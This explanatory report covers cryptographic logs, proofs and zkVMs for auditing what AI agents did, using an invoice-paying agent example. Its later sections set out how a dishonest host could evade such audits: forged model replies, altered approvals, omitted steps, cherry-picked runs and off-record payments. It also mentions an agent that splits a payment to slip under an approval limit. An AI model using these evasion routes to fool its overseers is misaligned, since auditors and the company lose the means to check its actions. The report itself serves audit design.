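# Verifiable execution evidence for AI agents: what cryptographic proofs and attested hardware can show about what an agent did

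## What an AI agent records, and who could falsify the record

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out by calling tools that send emails, edit files or move money. Verifiable execution evidence is data that lets an outsider check what such an agent did without trusting whoever ran it. Most of this evidence comes from cryptographic proofs and attested hardware. A cryptographic proof lets one party convince another that a computation followed stated rules. Attested hardware is a processor that signs a statement of which program it loaded. Both technologies are older than today's language models, and researchers are now adapting them to agents.

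Part of the demand for records comes from law. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Who writes the records matters at least as much as the cryptography, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the article does not specify who has to write them or which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

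### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt. The model outputs either an answer, which ends the turn, or a tool call. The program runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends it to the model again. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that this loop was the most common pattern, with implementations ranging from a few simple lines to complex concurrent code.

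The loop is easier to reason about as a state machine. Write s(t) for the state before step t, meaning everything the program has stored so far. Write m(t) for the model's reply at that step and o(t) for the result of the tool that the reply asked for. The program then computes the next state by a fixed function F:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), m(t), o(t))

F is ordinary deterministic code, and all the randomness is in the model. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) formally defines an agent as a set of states, a function that turns a state into a prompt, and a function that turns a state and a model reply into the next state, with random sampling only during the model call. That definition has no separate term for tool results. The notation here adds one because a tool result, such as a bank's answer, comes from outside the loop and nobody can recompute it from the state.

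Anyone who holds s(t), m(t) and o(t) can run F to check s(t+1), but they can't check m(t) or o(t) this way, because those values come from outside F.

The state also differs from the *transcript*, the ordered record of all inputs, model replies, tool calls and tool results. According to Bolin, when a Codex conversation grows too long, the program replaces the history with a shorter list, which includes an encrypted item that the program keeps but cannot read. To preserve a full transcript, a host has to store it alongside the state.

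### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company's agent reads incoming invoices, asks a model what to do and calls a payment tool. Under the company's published rule, the agent may pay up to 500 euros on its own, but a larger payment needs a recorded approval. The agent's *specification* consists of a machine-readable version of that rule and the definition of F. The agent has two invoices to process, number 17 for 320 euros and number 18 for 1,240 euros.

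| Step t | State s(t) | Model reply m(t) | Tool result o(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 and 18 unpaid, no approvals | Pay invoice 17, 320 euros | Bank: paid, reference P-901 |
| 1 | 17 paid, 18 unpaid, no approvals | Request approval for invoice 18, 1,240 euros | Approval service: A-7 granted by the finance manager for invoice 18, 1,240 euros |
| 2 | 17 paid, 18 unpaid, approval A-7 on file | Pay invoice 18, 1,240 euros, under A-7 | Bank: paid, reference P-902 |

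In the final state, s(3), both invoices are paid and 1,560 euros have been spent. Checking the rule by hand takes a few seconds: 320 euros is below the limit, step 1 moves no money, and A-7 covers the payment in step 2.

A-7 names the invoice and the exact amount. Zhao argues that an approval counts as evidence only when it covers the arguments of the action, since a general "go ahead" would apply equally to a payment of 12,400 euros. The source of the approval also matters. In a hypothetical teaching case from Zhao, a user clicks a confirmation in the agent's own chat window and the agent sends an email with an attachment, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching entry. The email violates the policy in that example because the agent's own software wrote the only record of consent.

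### Who writes the transcript

Five parties are involved in those three steps. The *user* is the company, which owns the money. The *host*, say an outside contractor, controls the machine that runs the loop. The *model provider* runs the language model, which the host calls through an interface. The *tool providers* are the bank and the approval service. The *verifier* is the company's auditor, who arrives weeks later and saw none of the steps happen. One party can have several of these roles. For example, someone who runs Codex on a laptop is both user and host.

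Researchers disagree about whom to suspect of falsifying the record. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the host as fully malicious, limited only in computing power, and assumes that the model and tool services behave as advertised. Known cases support suspicion of the host, including developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses a dishonest provider, which could swap the advertised model for another or make up the results of tools that it hosts, even if the loop runs on the user's own device. Each assumption fits some deployments, and evidence designed against a dishonest host may be worthless against a dishonest provider.

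In the invoice table, the replies come from the model provider and the results from the bank and the approval service, but the contractor's software wrote down every line. This arrangement is normal. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent, and found none. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind, and three keep a log that the framework itself writes. A language model made these judgements from the source code. A model from a second vendor also found no such record and differed on only one framework, where it gave partial credit, but no human re-checked this particular property. New formats seem to follow the same arrangement. Slides for a record of agent sessions proposed at the IETF, the internet standards body, include a field for the recording agent, and the sample entry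 is the coding tool itself.

The provider's copy can sometimes serve as a second record. Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger of model traffic outside the agent's software, and on one set of runs the provider's stored copy of every call matched it byte for byte. But Bolin notes that some OpenAI customers opt for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their data. For those customers, the host may hold the only copy of the model's replies.

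### What signatures and hashes establish

Tamper-evident logs rely mainly on two old tools, digital signatures and cryptographic hashes. A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the contractor signs the transcript, the auditor can verify that exactly those bytes were signed with the contractor's key. A *cryptographic hash* is a function that turns data of any length into a short fixed-length value, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Changing 1,240 to 1,420 anywhere in the transcript therefore changes its hash.

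A *hash chain* links entries together. If H is the hash function, each new value covers the latest entry and the value before it:

c(t) = H(c(t−1), entry t)

For the invoice agent, c(2) depends on all three steps. An auditor who received c(2) on the day can tell later whether anyone has changed steps 0 to 2. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies such methods to agent runs, credits the linking idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

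A *Merkle tree* gives the same protection but lets an auditor check one entry without having all the others. The logger hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. To show that a payment belongs to a log of 1,000 entries, the host supplies the entry and about ten neighbouring hashes, and the auditor recomputes the path to the root. The number of hashes needed grows only with the logarithm of the log's length. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of 3 kilobytes. Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates, uses Merkle trees.

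These constructions work as designed. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a hash chain computed under a secret key, on logs of ten entries, with five kinds of tampering: editing a field, deleting an entry, swapping two entries, replacing an entry's code with random digits, and splicing in a forged entry. The check caught all 500 attempts. This was expected, since nobody without the key can compute a valid code, and a missed attempt would have meant a bug. However, a host who runs the logger usually has the key, and can use it to compute valid codes for a falsified log.

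*BioFirewall* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own audit log. Someone who controls both the log and the checker can rewrite the log from any point and recompute the chain. Removing entries from the end is even easier, because what remains is still a valid chain. The remedy is to give a second party the latest hash and the number of entries. If the contractor sends c(2) to the auditor at noon, the auditor can detect any later change to those three steps.

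Before noon the contractor can write anything in the log. If nobody had asked the finance manager and the contractor had simply typed A-7, the transcript would be identical, and the chain and signature would still verify. Dai and colleagues ran this kind of test on aider, a coding agent to which they had added a hash chain. In 14 runs they made the software leave a model reply out of its record, and in 14 more they made it insert a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because a hash covers whatever the software feeds into it. People offer signed logs as audit trails, but signing a log doesn't prevent the software from recording false entries or omitting real ones.

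Records can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends three, the software refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the refusal. Refusals for this or one other reason left gaps in 19 of 28 unmodified runs that Dai and colleagues made with one model. The refused calls did not run, so the damage is modest, but the record doesn't show that the model asked for them. In total, Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with their outside ledger and found 33 that would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

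Missing entries are a harder problem than false ones, and Zhao gives a short proof of why. Applied to the invoices, the proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent made only the two payments in the table. In the other, it also paid 4,000 euros without approval, and the contractor left that payment out of the log. The contractor's log is identical in both cases, so any check that reads only the log must give the same result. Such a check can therefore never establish that every payment followed the rule. Signing the log or lodging its hash with the auditor doesn't change this. A bank statement would expose the omission, because it comes from someone else and would list all three payments.

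The claim is much easier to refute than to support. One logged payment above 500 euros refutes it if the approval service has a complete register with no matching approval. To support the claim, the auditor would need *trace completeness*, the property that the transcript contains every step and every outside action. Some designs explicitly exclude this property. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors agent logs on a blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal and protects only the events that reach the recorder.

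### The vocabulary of proofs

Hashes and signatures fix the contents of the record. To check that the recorded steps obeyed the rule, the auditor can rerun F on the transcript. This works for three invoices, but less well for a million steps or when the company does not want the auditor to see its suppliers' prices. Cryptographic proofs are for those cases. The party that makes the proof, here the host, is called the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier.

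The prover first publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. A commitment can be made by hashing the data together with a secret random number. Without the random number, someone who saw the hash of "1,240 euros" could recover the amount by hashing every plausible amount and comparing the results. Suppose the host commits to s(2) and s(3) this way.

A *statement* is the claim to be proved, and a *witness* is the data, often private, that makes it true. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) gives the general form of a statement as "there is a witness w such that R(pub, w) = 0", and mentions an agent approving an invoice as a typical case. The public data, pub, could be the two commitments and an identifier of the specification, for instance. The witness w holds the contents of both states, the model's reply and the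 bank's answer. R is an arithmetic expression that equals zero exactly when the rule holds.

Gabbay's translation from logic to arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Equality becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Let r be 0 if a payment is at most 500 euros and 1 otherwise. The rule "at most 500, or approved for this amount" then becomes:

r × (approved amount − paid amount)² = 0

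For invoice 17, r is 0, so the product is 0 whatever number replaces the missing approval. For invoice 18, the product is 1 × (1,240 − 1,240)², which is also 0. If A-7 had covered only 1,200 euros, the product would be 1 × 40² = 1,600, and the check would fail. A full version would also compare the invoice number and the payee by adding more squares inside the second factor.

A proof system has *completeness* if an honest prover with a valid witness can always convince the verifier. If the contractor followed the rule and has the records, the auditor's check passes. (Auditors also use the word for a different property, that a record has nothing missing, which this report calls trace completeness.) *Soundness* means that a prover can get a false statement accepted only with negligible probability. Thaler's *Verifiable Computing* distinguishes proofs, which are sound against any prover, from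 arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Nearly all the short proofs in practical use are arguments.

The auditor needs assurance that the host actually has data that matches the commitment and satisfies the rule, not just that such data exists. A hash maps an unlimited number of possible files to one short value, so for a given commitment, some file very likely meets both conditions even if nobody could ever find it. An argument *of knowledge* provides the needed assurance because any prover who can produce an accepted proof could also produce the witness.

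*Succinctness* means that the proof is short and that checking it takes far less work than redoing the computation. In the systems that Nitulescu, in *zk-SNARKs*, introduces, the length of the proof does not depend on the size of the witness, so a proof about a fat folder of invoices need be no longer than a proof about one. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The auditor would learn that the payment complied and nothing about the supplier or the price. The formal test, which Grigor and colleagues adopt for agents, asks for a simulator that never sees the transcript and still produces proofs that nobody can tell from real ones. If that is possible, the real proofs cannot be leaking anything. (The simulator gets powers that a real prover lacks, so its existence does not help a forger.)

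A *SNARK* (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) combines these properties in one message that the verifier can check without asking the prover anything. A zkSNARK is also zero-knowledge. Writing a rule as arithmetic is laborious for anything more complex than the payment limit. A *zkVM* is a virtual machine that avoids this work by running an ordinary program and outputting a proof that the program ran correctly on given data. The company's developers would write F in a normal programming language, and the zkVM would produce a receipt for the step from s(2) to s(3). Gabbay lists Cairo, RISC Zero and Jolt as examples.

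### Integrity and secrecy

For agents, the aim is usually integrity rather than secrecy, at least to begin with, although the "zk" in these names suggests hiding something. *Integrity* means that the record and the computation are correct and unaltered, and *secrecy* means that outsiders cannot read them. Either can exist without the other. An encrypted transcript can contain an invented approval, and a company could post a correct transcript on its website.

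o1Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, a post by a company that builds such proof technology, concedes that where everything can be disclosed, "plaintext and a signature will do". For checking F this is right. An auditor with access to the three steps can recompute them and has no use for a SNARK. It does assume that the lines in the transcript are genuine, though, and the auditor's signature check covers only the contractor. The company's pressing questions are whether A-7 really came from the approval service and P-902 from the bank. Hiding the price of invoice 18 can wait.

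Grigor and colleagues plan for a verifier who follows the protocol but would still learn any access keys or private prompts that the evidence exposed. The contractor's software sends a credential with every call to the bank, so any evidence it gives the auditor about P-902 must leave that credential out.

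## Proving that one recorded step followed a published specification

When the auditor can't rerun F on the transcript, the host can run the check and send a proof of the outcome. Someone first writes the rule in a formal language, and a compiler turns it into equations. The host fills in the unknowns from the transcript and generates a short proof. The auditor then checks the proof with a verifier key that the company has approved for that rule.

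In June 2026 Gabbay proposed attaching such proofs, which he calls cryptographic certificates of validity, to the actions of AI agents. Each certificate would arrive with a proposed action, so the receiving system could refuse any action without one. The same mathematics applies to a step already in the record, but if that step was a payment, the auditor can only object to it and cannot stop it.

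### Turning the rule into equations

Gabbay writes rules in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "equals" and "for all". Each formula becomes an expression whose value is zero when the formula is true and positive when it is false. (Unix programs use the same convention, with exit code 0 for success.) Besides the rules for equality, "and" and "or" from the previous section, the translation covers whole tables and range checks:

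| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| t = t′ | (t − t′)² |
| A and B | A + B |
| A or B | A × B |
| A holds for every entry in a table | The sum of A over all entries |
| A range check, such as "below 501" | 0 if it holds, 1 if it fails |

Squaring the differences keeps them from cancelling out. Suppose the amount and the payee's account number must both match the approval, and a dishonest payment has an amount 40 too high and an account number 40 too low. Plain differences would add up to zero and the payment would pass. The squares add up to 3,200, so the payment fails. No part of a formula can be negative, so a sum is zero only if every part is zero. Gabbay (2024) had already worked out the underlying theory in *Arithmetisation of computation via polynomial semantics for first-order logic*.

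Now take the company's limit in a slightly coarser form, "amount below 501, or approved = 1". The number is 501 because the language compares whole numbers strictly, so "at most 500" has to become "below 501". An agent that pays in cents would need 50,001. Suppose invoice 19 arrives, for 620 euros. The range check fails and contributes a 1. Without an approval the formula gives

1 × (0 − 1)² = 1

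and the payment is invalid. With an approval it gives

1 × (1 − 1)² = 1 × 0 = 0

and the payment is valid. A bare flag is weaker than the earlier formula, which compared the approved amount with the paid amount. An approval for 62 euros would also set the flag to 1.

In the published language, a range check covers every entry in a table and returns a single 0 or 1, which can cause errors when several payments are checked at once. If invoices 17 and 18 share a table, the 1,240 euros on invoice 18 makes the check fail and return 1, and that 1 also multiplies the term for invoice 17. Invoice 17 has no approval because it needs none, so its term becomes 1 × (0 − 1)² = 1 and the two compliant payments fail together. Giving each payment its own table avoids the problem.

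The range check is defined by cases, but a proof system needs equations. The usual solution is to work with bits, because a number b is a bit exactly when b × (b − 1) = 0. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, proves that a hidden amount is within a cap by showing that both the amount and the cap minus the amount fit into 32 bits. With a cap of 500 euros, an amount of 320 euros leaves 180, which is 128 + 32 + 16 + 4. An amount of 620 euros leaves −120, which cannot be written as a sum of 32 bits with positive weights.

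The sums of squares also need care because most proof systems compute modulo a large prime, where nonzero squares can add up to zero. For example, 1² + 2² = 5, which is 0 modulo 5. Gabbay says he chose this version of the translation for clarity, and points to systems such as Zinc that can reason about integers. A compiler for a more conventional system could keep the equations separate instead of adding them.

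### Correct values without the links

A payment limit concerns one entry at a time. Other rules depend on earlier results, and Gabbay's example of these is the calculation of powers. The definition has a base case, a⁰ = 1, and a recursive step, aᵇ⁺¹ = a × aᵇ. The prover supplies a table in which each entry points to the entry it builds on. For 2² the table could look like this:

| Entry | a | b | Claimed value of aᵇ | Pointer |
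|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 (unused) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Every entry must satisfy the base case or the recursive step. Entry 3 fails the base case because (2 − 0)² + (4 − 1)² = 13, not 0. For the recursive step, the formula follows the pointer to entry 2 and checks that a is the same, that b is one higher in entry 3, and that 4 = 2 × 2. All three differences are zero, so this step gives 0. The formula expresses "or" by multiplying the two results, so entry 3 gets 13 × 0 = 0 and passes.

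If we delete the first two entries, only the claim that 2² = 4 remains, with its pointer to entry 2. The claim is true, but the pointer leads outside the table, so the range check on pointers fails and the certificate is invalid. Pointing the entry at itself doesn't help. The recursive step would then require 2 = 2 + 1 and 4 = 2 × 4. The squared errors add up to 1 + 16 = 17, and the product is 13 × 17 = 221.

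Gabbay's other failing table has all three values correct and good pointers in the two entries that need them, but the unused pointer in the base case is 0. The calculation is correct, but the table fails because the range check applies to every pointer, including unused ones. Changing the 0 to a 1 fixes it.

For agents, Gabbay distinguishes checking whether an action complies from checking whether it carries evidence that it complies. In the invoice log, the payment of 1,240 euros could carry a pointer to the entry for approval A-7, and the formula would follow that pointer and compare the invoice number and amount in the two entries. A payment entry that only contained the word "approved" would fail.

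The prover's work also depends on how the rule is written. With the definition above, a table for a¹⁰⁰⁰ needs 1,001 entries. Gabbay gives a second definition that halves the exponent at each step, so the table needs only 11.

### Making the proof and checking it

To get a short proof out of a long table, the prover turns the columns of data into polynomials. For example, the polynomial (X² − X + 2)/2 gives the claimed values 1, 2 and 4 at X = 1, 2 and 3. A rule about all entries then becomes an equation between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so testing the equation at one random point is enough. If the degree is a million and the numbers are around 250 bits long, a false equation passes with probability below one in 10⁶⁰.

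The prover has to commit to its polynomials before it knows the point at which they will be checked, or it could tailor them to pass. In an interactive protocol, the verifier picks the point after receiving the commitments. In a SNARK, the prover computes it by hashing the commitments, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The hash can also include other data. Gopalakrishna's system adds the order number, a one-time request number and the names of both agents, so a valid proof for one order fails if presented for another.

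The resulting certificate in Gabbay's proposal has six fields. Filled in for the payment of invoice 18, it might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy identifier | The payment rule, and the version of the compiler that translated it |
| Action | Pay invoice 18, 1,240 euros |
| Public data | The commitments to s(2) and s(3) |
| Verifier key | The key for this rule's equations |
| Parameter hash | A hash of the proof system's settings |
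| Proof | The short cryptographic proof itself |

If the company wanted to hide the price, the action field would need a commitment to the payment instead of the plain amount.

A setup program derives the verifier key from the equations, so a different rule has a different key. The auditor should compare the key in the certificate with an approved list, because a contractor who could choose the key could use one for a rule that permits everything, and the proof would still verify. Gopalakrishna deals with the same risk by having a governance team sign every rule. Otherwise a compromised agent could register a cap of 2³¹ and truthfully prove that it had stayed below that cap.

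The equations must also tie the private data to the record. The statement is only that some witness exists, so without this tie the contractor could set the approval flag to 1 and prove a statement about numbers that appear in no transcript. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) lists four conditions that the equations should enforce together: the prover must know the agent's secret key, the request must match a public hash, the context must match another public hash, and the private data must satisfy the policy. Without the condition on the request, a proof for one payment could authorise a different one.

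Their prototype implements part of this with Groth16, a widely used SNARK. Its circuit consists of 531 equations. On a desktop processor, producing a proof took about 352 milliseconds and verifying one took about 309, including the time to start the program. The proof was 805 bytes long. No independent cryptographer has audited the circuit, and any change to the policy requires a new circuit. A complete version would probably be slower, because the design hashes the agent's plan with SHA-256, and a standard SHA-256 circuit alone takes tens of thousands of equations. With only 531 equations, the prototype probably computes that hash outside the proof. In that case, the proof would not show that the plan that passed the policy check is the same as the plan in the public statement.

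Gopalakrishna's cap proof is closer to the invoice rule and much faster. It shows that a client's order is within a 10-million-dollar cap without disclosing the amount, which was 7.35 million in the test. On one virtual processor core, proving took 6.2 milliseconds and verifying took 1.0, and the proof was 608 bytes. However, it proves only one comparison on one committed number, with no approval, pointer or state. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) had earlier described the full path from policy to circuit to proof, using a rule that compared an agent's clearance with the data's classification. According to Gopalakrishna, the proving times in that paper came from a simulation.

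Gabbay reports no implementation or benchmark and lists both as future work. The figures above show that proving a step followed a small rule takes little computation if someone writes the circuit for that rule. The computation needed to compile a company's policy from first-order logic is still unmeasured.

### Proving that the loop's own code ran

A zkVM proves that an ordinary program, written in a language such as Rust, ran correctly, so the rules don't have to be translated into equations. The zkVM's own equations describe a virtual processor and are the same for every program. They require, for example, that an addition instruction leave the correct sum in the correct register. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a proposal for holding agents accountable, uses a zkVM to let an agent prove that its program ran correctly without revealing the code.

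For step 2 of the invoice example, the program would read s(2), the model's reply and the bank's answer as private inputs. It would compute s(3) and output the commitments to s(2) and s(3). The auditor would check the resulting receipt against an identifier computed from the compiled program. RISC Zero calls this identifier the image ID, and it serves as the approved key.

The program inside the zkVM can't contact the bank and only receives the bank's answer as data. Developers therefore have to separate F from the code that uses the network. This is easy when the loop is a few lines long, but it could be most of the work in an agent with many concurrent parts.

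Proving that F ran does not also prove that the limit held. If F lacks the 500-euro check, the zkVM will produce a valid receipt for an unapproved payment of 4,000 euros. The developers can add a line that aborts the program when a payment breaks the rule, so that no successful receipt can exist for that step. The auditor then has to find that line in the source and confirm that no path through the program avoids it.

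A zkVM proof often starts out large. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which gives an agent a cryptographic identity on a blockchain, uses the zkVM SP1 in two stages. SP1 first produces a proof of several megabytes, which takes little computation but is too big to post on the chain. It then wraps this proof in a Groth16 proof, and the result is about 1.5 kilobytes, including the public values. An auditor with an ordinary computer could accept the larger proof, which would let the host skip the second stage.

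The cost of a proof depends heavily on how much code it covers. *The First Zero-Knowledge Proof of AI Safety Judgment* (Garden) describes a commercial service from Mnemom that monitors agents. A language model reads an agent's reasoning and lists concerns, and a small fixed function turns the list into a verdict. Only that function runs in RISC Zero, and the company reports a cost of about half a US cent per proof. The service proves every verdict of a violation and a random tenth of the rest, so a false "clear" verdict, the kind a dishonest monitor would want, has a 90% chance of having no proof.

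At the other end, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) puts a zkVM proof in *Binding Agent ID* at about 120 seconds. This figure comes from a competing proposal, which describes the proof as covering full model inference, so it is a poor guide to the time needed to prove a function that updates a list of invoices. At that speed, a million steps would take one machine almost four years. At half a cent each, they would cost $5,000. Neither figure is an independent measurement of an agent loop, and the two are too far apart for a company to budget on.

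| | Rule compiled to equations | Loop code in a zkVM |
|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | The rule, the compiler version and the verifier key | The source of F and the program identifier |
| What someone has to audit | The rule, its translation and the circuit for it | F, its compilation and the zkVM |
| What the proof covers | The conditions in the rule | Everything F computed, including any checks written into it |
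| Reported prover cost | 6.2 ms (Gopalakrishna) and 352 ms (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández), for small rules | About $0.005 (Garden, vendor's claim) and 120 s (*Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, second-hand) |

The audit row is probably the most important for a company choosing between the two. All users of a zkVM share the same processor equations, so one careful audit serves everyone. Gabbay cites work that used the proof assistant Lean to verify how one zkVM, Cairo, represents program execution. A circuit for one company's payment rule has no such community of users to share an audit. However, a finance manager can read "below 501, or approved" and object to it, while few will read a state machine in Rust. For a few payment limits, equations written for the rule look like the better choice. A zkVM makes more sense when the auditor needs to know that the whole state was updated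 correctly.

### Proof-carrying code

Gabbay presents his certificates as a cryptographic relative of *proof-carrying code*, which Necula introduced in 1997. With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that the program satisfies the recipient's safety policy, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Gabbay objects that this requires access to the program's internals. His certificates cover only the action, so the agent can be a black box.

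That objection applies to the 1997 version but not to all later versions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) also treats the agent as a black box, but without a SNARK. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip for at most 2,000 euros, in hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Every tool call must carry a proof written in Lean. A gatekeeper program called the Airlock works out which statement needs a proof, checks the proof and only then makes the call. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the required statement is false and no proof of it can pass. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5.

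*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar gatekeeper for file operations. In its example, the gatekeeper lets an agent tidying up old notes delete the user's own 52-day-old draft but stops it from deleting a shared team document.

The Airlock acts before the bank has answered, so a Lean proof for a payment must hold for every answer that the model of the bank allows, including possible fees. A certificate for a recorded step has to cover only the one answer in the transcript. Making the certificate takes only computing power, but finding a Lean proof can take ingenuity, so an agent may fail to find one even when the payment is acceptable.

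The Airlock is simple, but it has to stand between the agent and its tools, and both parties have to trust the machine it runs on. It can stop a bad payment, which no later audit can do. An auditor who arrives weeks afterwards, and may not see the prices, needs something like Gabbay's certificate instead.

### Keeping the rule itself secret

So far the rule has been public and the data private. ERC-8354, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, reverses this. Its motivating example is a corporate expense card. The card company checks every purchase against secret fraud rules, because publishing them would teach people how to evade them. Under the draft, everyone can see an agent's payment on the blockchain, but the proof hides the rules that permitted it.

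The owner of the rules first registers a hash of them. When an agent wants to act, the owner's software evaluates the rules and produces a proof of the verdict. The public part of the proof identifies the agent, the action, the registered rules and the one address that may use the verdict. It also includes an expiry time and a single-use number. Before carrying out the action, a contract on the blockchain recomputes the action's hash and proceeds only if it matches the hash in the verdict, the verdict is "allow" and the proof is valid. The proving program must compute the verdict from the rules, so the owner can't just supply "allow".

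The rules in this design are part of the witness, and the program is a general interpreter that can evaluate any rules in its language. If each ruleset had its own circuit, a weekly rule change would mean a new verifier key every week on every blockchain that uses it. With an interpreter, the key stays the same and only the registered hash changes. Each proof takes more computation because it covers an interpreter as well as a rule, but that burden falls on the owner of the rules. The same approach would help with the prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, where every policy change needs a new circuit.

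Owners must not mix a secret random number into the hash if their rules are hard to guess. This lets an auditor who later receives the rules confirm that they match the registered hash. If the rules are easy to guess, such as the invoice company's limit, owners must add random padding to them before hashing them.

The draft acknowledges a weakness of hidden rules. An owner can register a ruleset that allows everything, and its proofs will verify. An agent that receives a refusal can't tell whether the owner applied a harsh rule correctly or a fair rule incorrectly. Until the owner shows the rules to someone, the public knows only that the agent passed a check against rules nobody else has seen.

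The draft standard also depends on two other Ethereum proposals and cannot become final until they are. The reference code includes a working interpreter circuit, but the contract tests use a stand-in for the real proof verifier.

### The claim that the proof supports

Suppose the contractor sends the auditor a valid certificate for step 2, made with the approved key. Then the equations came to zero for some private data that match the public commitments. Those data include the model's reply, approval A-7 and the bank's answer, as the contractor's software recorded them. The certificate would be equally valid if the contractor had invented the approval.

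The proof would also be valid if the payment had never gone out, or if a different one had. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that a proof about a request cannot show that the software later carried it out. A recorded bank reply does not fill this gap, because it enters the proof as just another line of the transcript. Even with flawless cryptography and a well-chosen rule, then, the auditor can conclude only that the step obeyed the rule given the recorded replies and results.

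## Why the machine that runs the agent still has to be trusted

A step certificate proves that some witness satisfies the equations, but the host picks the witness and computes the commitments from it. A dishonest contractor in the invoice example therefore has at least five ways to mislead the auditor without breaking any cryptography.

### Cheating with valid certificates

The simplest way is for the contractor to write the model's reply by hand. Suppose that at step 2 the model advised holding invoice 18 because the account number on it differed from the one on file. The contractor replaces this reply with "Pay invoice 18, 1,240 euros, under A-7". F accepts any reply in the right format, and the amounts match, so the formula still gives zero. The contractor could even skip the model call and save the fee. The payment would still obey the rule, but the company would not get the model review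 of its invoices that it wanted.

Altering a tool result can make the next step pass a check it should fail. Suppose the finance manager approved only 1,040 euros. If step 1 is recorded honestly, the formula gives 1 × (1,040 − 1,240)² = 40,000 at step 2, and the contractor cannot get a certificate for that step. So the contractor changes the approval to 1,240 euros when recording step 1. Step 1 moves no money, so it satisfies the payment rule and its certificate verifies. The false approval is now part of s(2), which step 2 reads, so the formula gives zero. The commitment to s(2) does not prevent this, because the contractor computed it after making the change.

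The contractor can also leave a step out. If the agent paid 4,000 euros on invoice 20 without approval between steps 1 and 2, no certificate can exist for that step, since 1 × (0 − 4,000)² is 16 million. But the contractor can delete the step and run F on the remaining replies and results, which produces states in which invoice 20 was never paid. These states would pass even if an auditor required each certificate to start from the state where the previous one ended.

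The contractor can sometimes get the result it wants without falsifying anything. Model replies are random samples, so the contractor can run the agent on invoice 18 five times and keep the transcript it likes best. If the model recommends payment in 20% of runs and otherwise flags the invoice as suspicious, the chance of at least one recommendation to pay is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, in five attempts and 89% in ten. The contractor only has to repeat the model calls, which don't move any money. Every line in the transcript it keeps is genuine, so even proof that the reply came from the model would not reveal the selection. The certificate verifies because a compliant step exists, and the statement it proves doesn't cover the discarded runs.

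Finally, the contractor can log in to the bank's website and pay 4,000 euros by hand. The loop never took that step, so there is nothing to certify, and the transcript accurately records everything the loop did. Gopalakrishna, whose gateway refuses any order without a valid proof, adds that the gateway must be the only route to the action, because "no proof system constrains an endpoint that remains reachable without one".

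Two more problems would remain even with an honest contractor. First, the rule may be poor. An agent that splits invoice 18 into payments of 500, 500 and 240 euros never needs an approval, and all three steps get valid certificates. Second, a bug in the compiler or the proof system could let a false statement pass verification.

### Six gaps

Researchers have no shared names for these gaps, so the labels in the table below are this report's own. Existing terms each cover one or two rows. Gopalakrishna uses "source-integrity gap" for cases where a proof covers a committed number that may differ from the number in the original database. Wang and colleagues' "end-to-end integrity gap" concerns a dishonest provider rather than a dishonest host. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) uses "trace completeness" to mean that every outside action has a log entry. This report's definition also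 requires every step to be logged, so it covers both the third and fourth rows.

| Gap | In the invoice example | Nearest term in the literature | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the model reply | The contractor writes the reply | "End-to-end integrity gap" (Wang and colleagues), for a dishonest provider | Authenticated replies from the provider, or a proof of the model's computation |
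| Origin of the tool result | The contractor raises the approved amount | "Source-integrity gap" (Gopalakrishna) | A signature or authenticated reply from the bank and the approval service |
| Omitted or discarded runs | A step disappears, or four runs out of five | "Cherry-picking" (Grigor and colleagues) | A register of runs and calls that someone other than the host keeps |
| Actions outside the record | The contractor pays through the bank's website | Failure of "trace completeness" (Rhodes and Kang) | Credentials that the host cannot use on its own, or the bank's own statement |
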